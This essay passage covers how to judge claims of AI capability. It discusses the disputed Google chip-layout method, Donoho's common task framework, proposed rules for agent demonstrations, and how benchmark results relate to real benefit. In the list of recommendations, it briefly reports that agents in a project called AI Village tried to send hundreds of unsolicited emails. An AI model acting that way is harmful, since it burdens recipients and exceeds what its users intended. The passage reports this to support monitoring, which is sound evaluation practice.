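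The Navier–Stokes problem carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, whose rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. Claims have been arriving much faster than that. At the end of November 2026, the commentator thezvi wrote in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics, and that Anthropic had shortened the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. This is one writer's passing remark, and independent mathematicians would need to confirm it. If they did, the result would be very strong evidence that a mathematician and a model can solve such a problem together, but it would not show how they had divided the work.

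### Google's chip layouts

The dispute over Google's chip-layout method has lasted longer and concerns a direct attempt to apply game-playing methods to practical work. Before a chip goes into production, engineers have to decide where to put its large components, mostly blocks of memory. Good positions keep the wires short and avoid congestion. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google (2021) treated this task as a game in which a program places one block at a time and gets a reward at the end, based on estimates of wire length, congestion and crowding. The researchers reported that, after practising on other designs, the program could produce a layout in under six hours that matched or beat the work of human experts. Google used the program's layouts in its own AI chips.

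In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce Google's method, but had to reconstruct parts that Google had not released. On their test designs, a commercial program generally did better than the method. In many cases simulated annealing also did better. This search method from the 1980s makes random changes and gradually stops accepting harmful ones. Igor Markov collected further objections in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), including that the original paper had not compared the method properly with existing tools.

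Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean answered in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the San Diego group had not first trained the system on other designs, had used far less computing power and had stopped training too early. They compared this to judging AlphaGo without letting it learn from earlier games. The San Diego group replied that Google's own code repository listed comparable results on one public design without that earlier training. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Google was defending its own work and Markov works for Synopsys, which sells chip-design software.

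*Nature*, which had published the original paper, attached a warning to it in September 2023, and Kahng withdrew a favourable commentary he had written for the journal. After an investigation, *Nature* kept the paper, removed the warning in 2024 and published an addendum from Google's researchers. By then, Google said it had used the method in three successive generations of its chips.

Google's use of its own chip-layout method is a real-world result, and it makes it very likely that the layouts are good enough for commercial chips. It is much weaker evidence that the method beats its rivals. A company might well adopt its own method even if it were only as good as the alternatives, so adoption is only a little more probable if the method is better. Outsiders cannot examine Google's confidential designs, and the public designs may not suit the method. Only a comparison on the same designs,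 with settings and computing budgets that both sides accepted beforehand, could show whether the method is better.

### The case for controlled tests

David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, gives the best-known defence of such comparisons in *50 Years of Data Science* (2017). The arrangement, which he calls the common task framework, requires public training data, competitors attempting the same prediction task, and a referee who automatically scores their programs on unseen data. The ImageNet contest worked this way.

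Donoho takes much of the history from the linguist Mark Liberman. After the critical report on machine translation in 1966, American funding for language technology largely stopped for years, partly because officials feared paying for impressive demonstrations that reflected no real progress. In the 1980s DARPA began supporting the field again, on condition that projects be scored objectively on a common test. This protected the agency from fraud and self-deception and let researchers see which ideas worked. Error rates then tended to fall by a steady percentage each year, mostly through many improvements too small for a demonstration to reveal.

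The main advantages of a controlled test are that other groups can repeat it and use it to rank systems and isolate causes. The three disputed cases lacked these advantages. If Google and its critics had shared designs and computing budgets from the start, they could have measured how much practice on earlier designs contributed instead of arguing about it.

Donoho's history is persuasive about speech and image recognition, where the shared task was close to what users wanted. A program that transcribes more test sentences correctly will usually transcribe more of a customer's sentences correctly. The history is weaker support for benchmarks of open-ended work. The maintainers who rejected half of the software repairs that passed the tests were judging qualities the tests did not measure.

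### What a single demonstration can show

Kapoor and colleagues accept most of Donoho's case and argue that benchmarks measure something different from what early warning requires. A benchmark with hundreds of tasks has to run each one cheaply and without human help, so it measures average performance on a small budget. For early warning, they want to know the most an agent can achieve with plenty of money and a person to clear away incidental obstacles. Institutions need time to prepare, because what is possible today only under favourable conditions may soon be cheap and common.

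They concede that a single success says little about a typical attempt. Their survey also found that almost every published evaluation of this kind lacked something basic, such as a record of human help or a clear statement of what it measured. They make six recommendations:

1. State which ability the evaluation measures and what would follow from a success. People argued about Anthropic's C compiler partly because it was unclear whether it was supposed to show persistence on a long task or software fit for use.
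2. Let people help with incidental obstacles, but record when, why and how they did so.
3. Study the agent's logs and publish them. Others cannot repeat the run exactly, but they can check what the researchers said about it.
4. Monitor the agent while it works, for instance with a second agent that flags anything odd. In a project called AI Village, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.
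5. Do trial runs first, to find faults in the set-up.
6. Report the cost along with the result, so readers can judge whether a larger budget would have achieved more.

These rules guard well against hidden help, and published logs make it harder for people with a stake in the result to exaggerate it. The rules do less to prevent selective reporting. None of the six requires researchers to announce an evaluation beforehand or to publish the ones that fail, so a trial run that goes badly could go unreported. Drug trials had the same problem. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish a trial unless its organisers registered it before enrolling the first patient. A public register of planned AI demonstrations would cost little and would make each success more convincing.

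### Possibility, reliability and effect

Much of the disagreement about real-world results arises because people use evidence for one question to answer another. The three questions are whether a system can do a task at all, how reliably it does the task, and what difference it makes to the people who use it.

One genuine success is enough to show that a system can do a task. If luck could not have produced the result, it hardly matters whether the success was selected from many attempts, because a system that cannot do the task will fail every time. A correct 50-page proof is good evidence of ability even if the model failed at everything else it tried. Hidden help and leaked answers matter a great deal, because they are the main ways a system could seem to do what it cannot. Logs and prompts are therefore more useful than further runs for checking whether the system can do the task.

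Measuring reliability requires counting all attempts, including failures, on tasks that resemble the intended use. One success in a single attempt is weak evidence, because at the usual 95% confidence it rules out only success rates below 5%. Users often need far higher reliability, as the calculations about self-driving cars showed. Kapoor and colleagues suggest reporting the success rate for a given budget, or the chance of at least one success in a stated number of attempts. The success rate is more useful to a customer who cannot easily tell a good attempt from a bad one.

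Effect requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, define the usefulness of a system as the change in what a person is able to do:

usefulness = ability after using the system − ability before

The "before" term can be either what the person could do before ever using the system or what they can do without it now. The choice can reverse the answer. Suppose a student can solve 6 problems out of 10 at the start of term. At the end, the student solves 9 with an AI tutor and 5 without it. The student solves 4 more problems with the tutor than without it, but 1 fewer alone than at the start of term. The tutor may not have caused that fall, since other things change during a term, so the researchers would also need to compare the student with similar students who had no tutor.

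Mondal and Bhardwaj collected 28 cases in education, health care, software and law in which good test results did not lead to a matching benefit. Because they gathered failures, their collection cannot show how often this happens, just as a collection of successful demonstrations cannot show how often agents succeed. It does show how large the gap can be. One system used in American hospitals to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, had done well in its developer's tests. In use, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all patients, so patients with sepsis were less than twice as likely to trigger an alert as patients in general. Even an accurate alert would help only if it reached doctors before they noticed the illness themselves and led them to treat the patient sooner.
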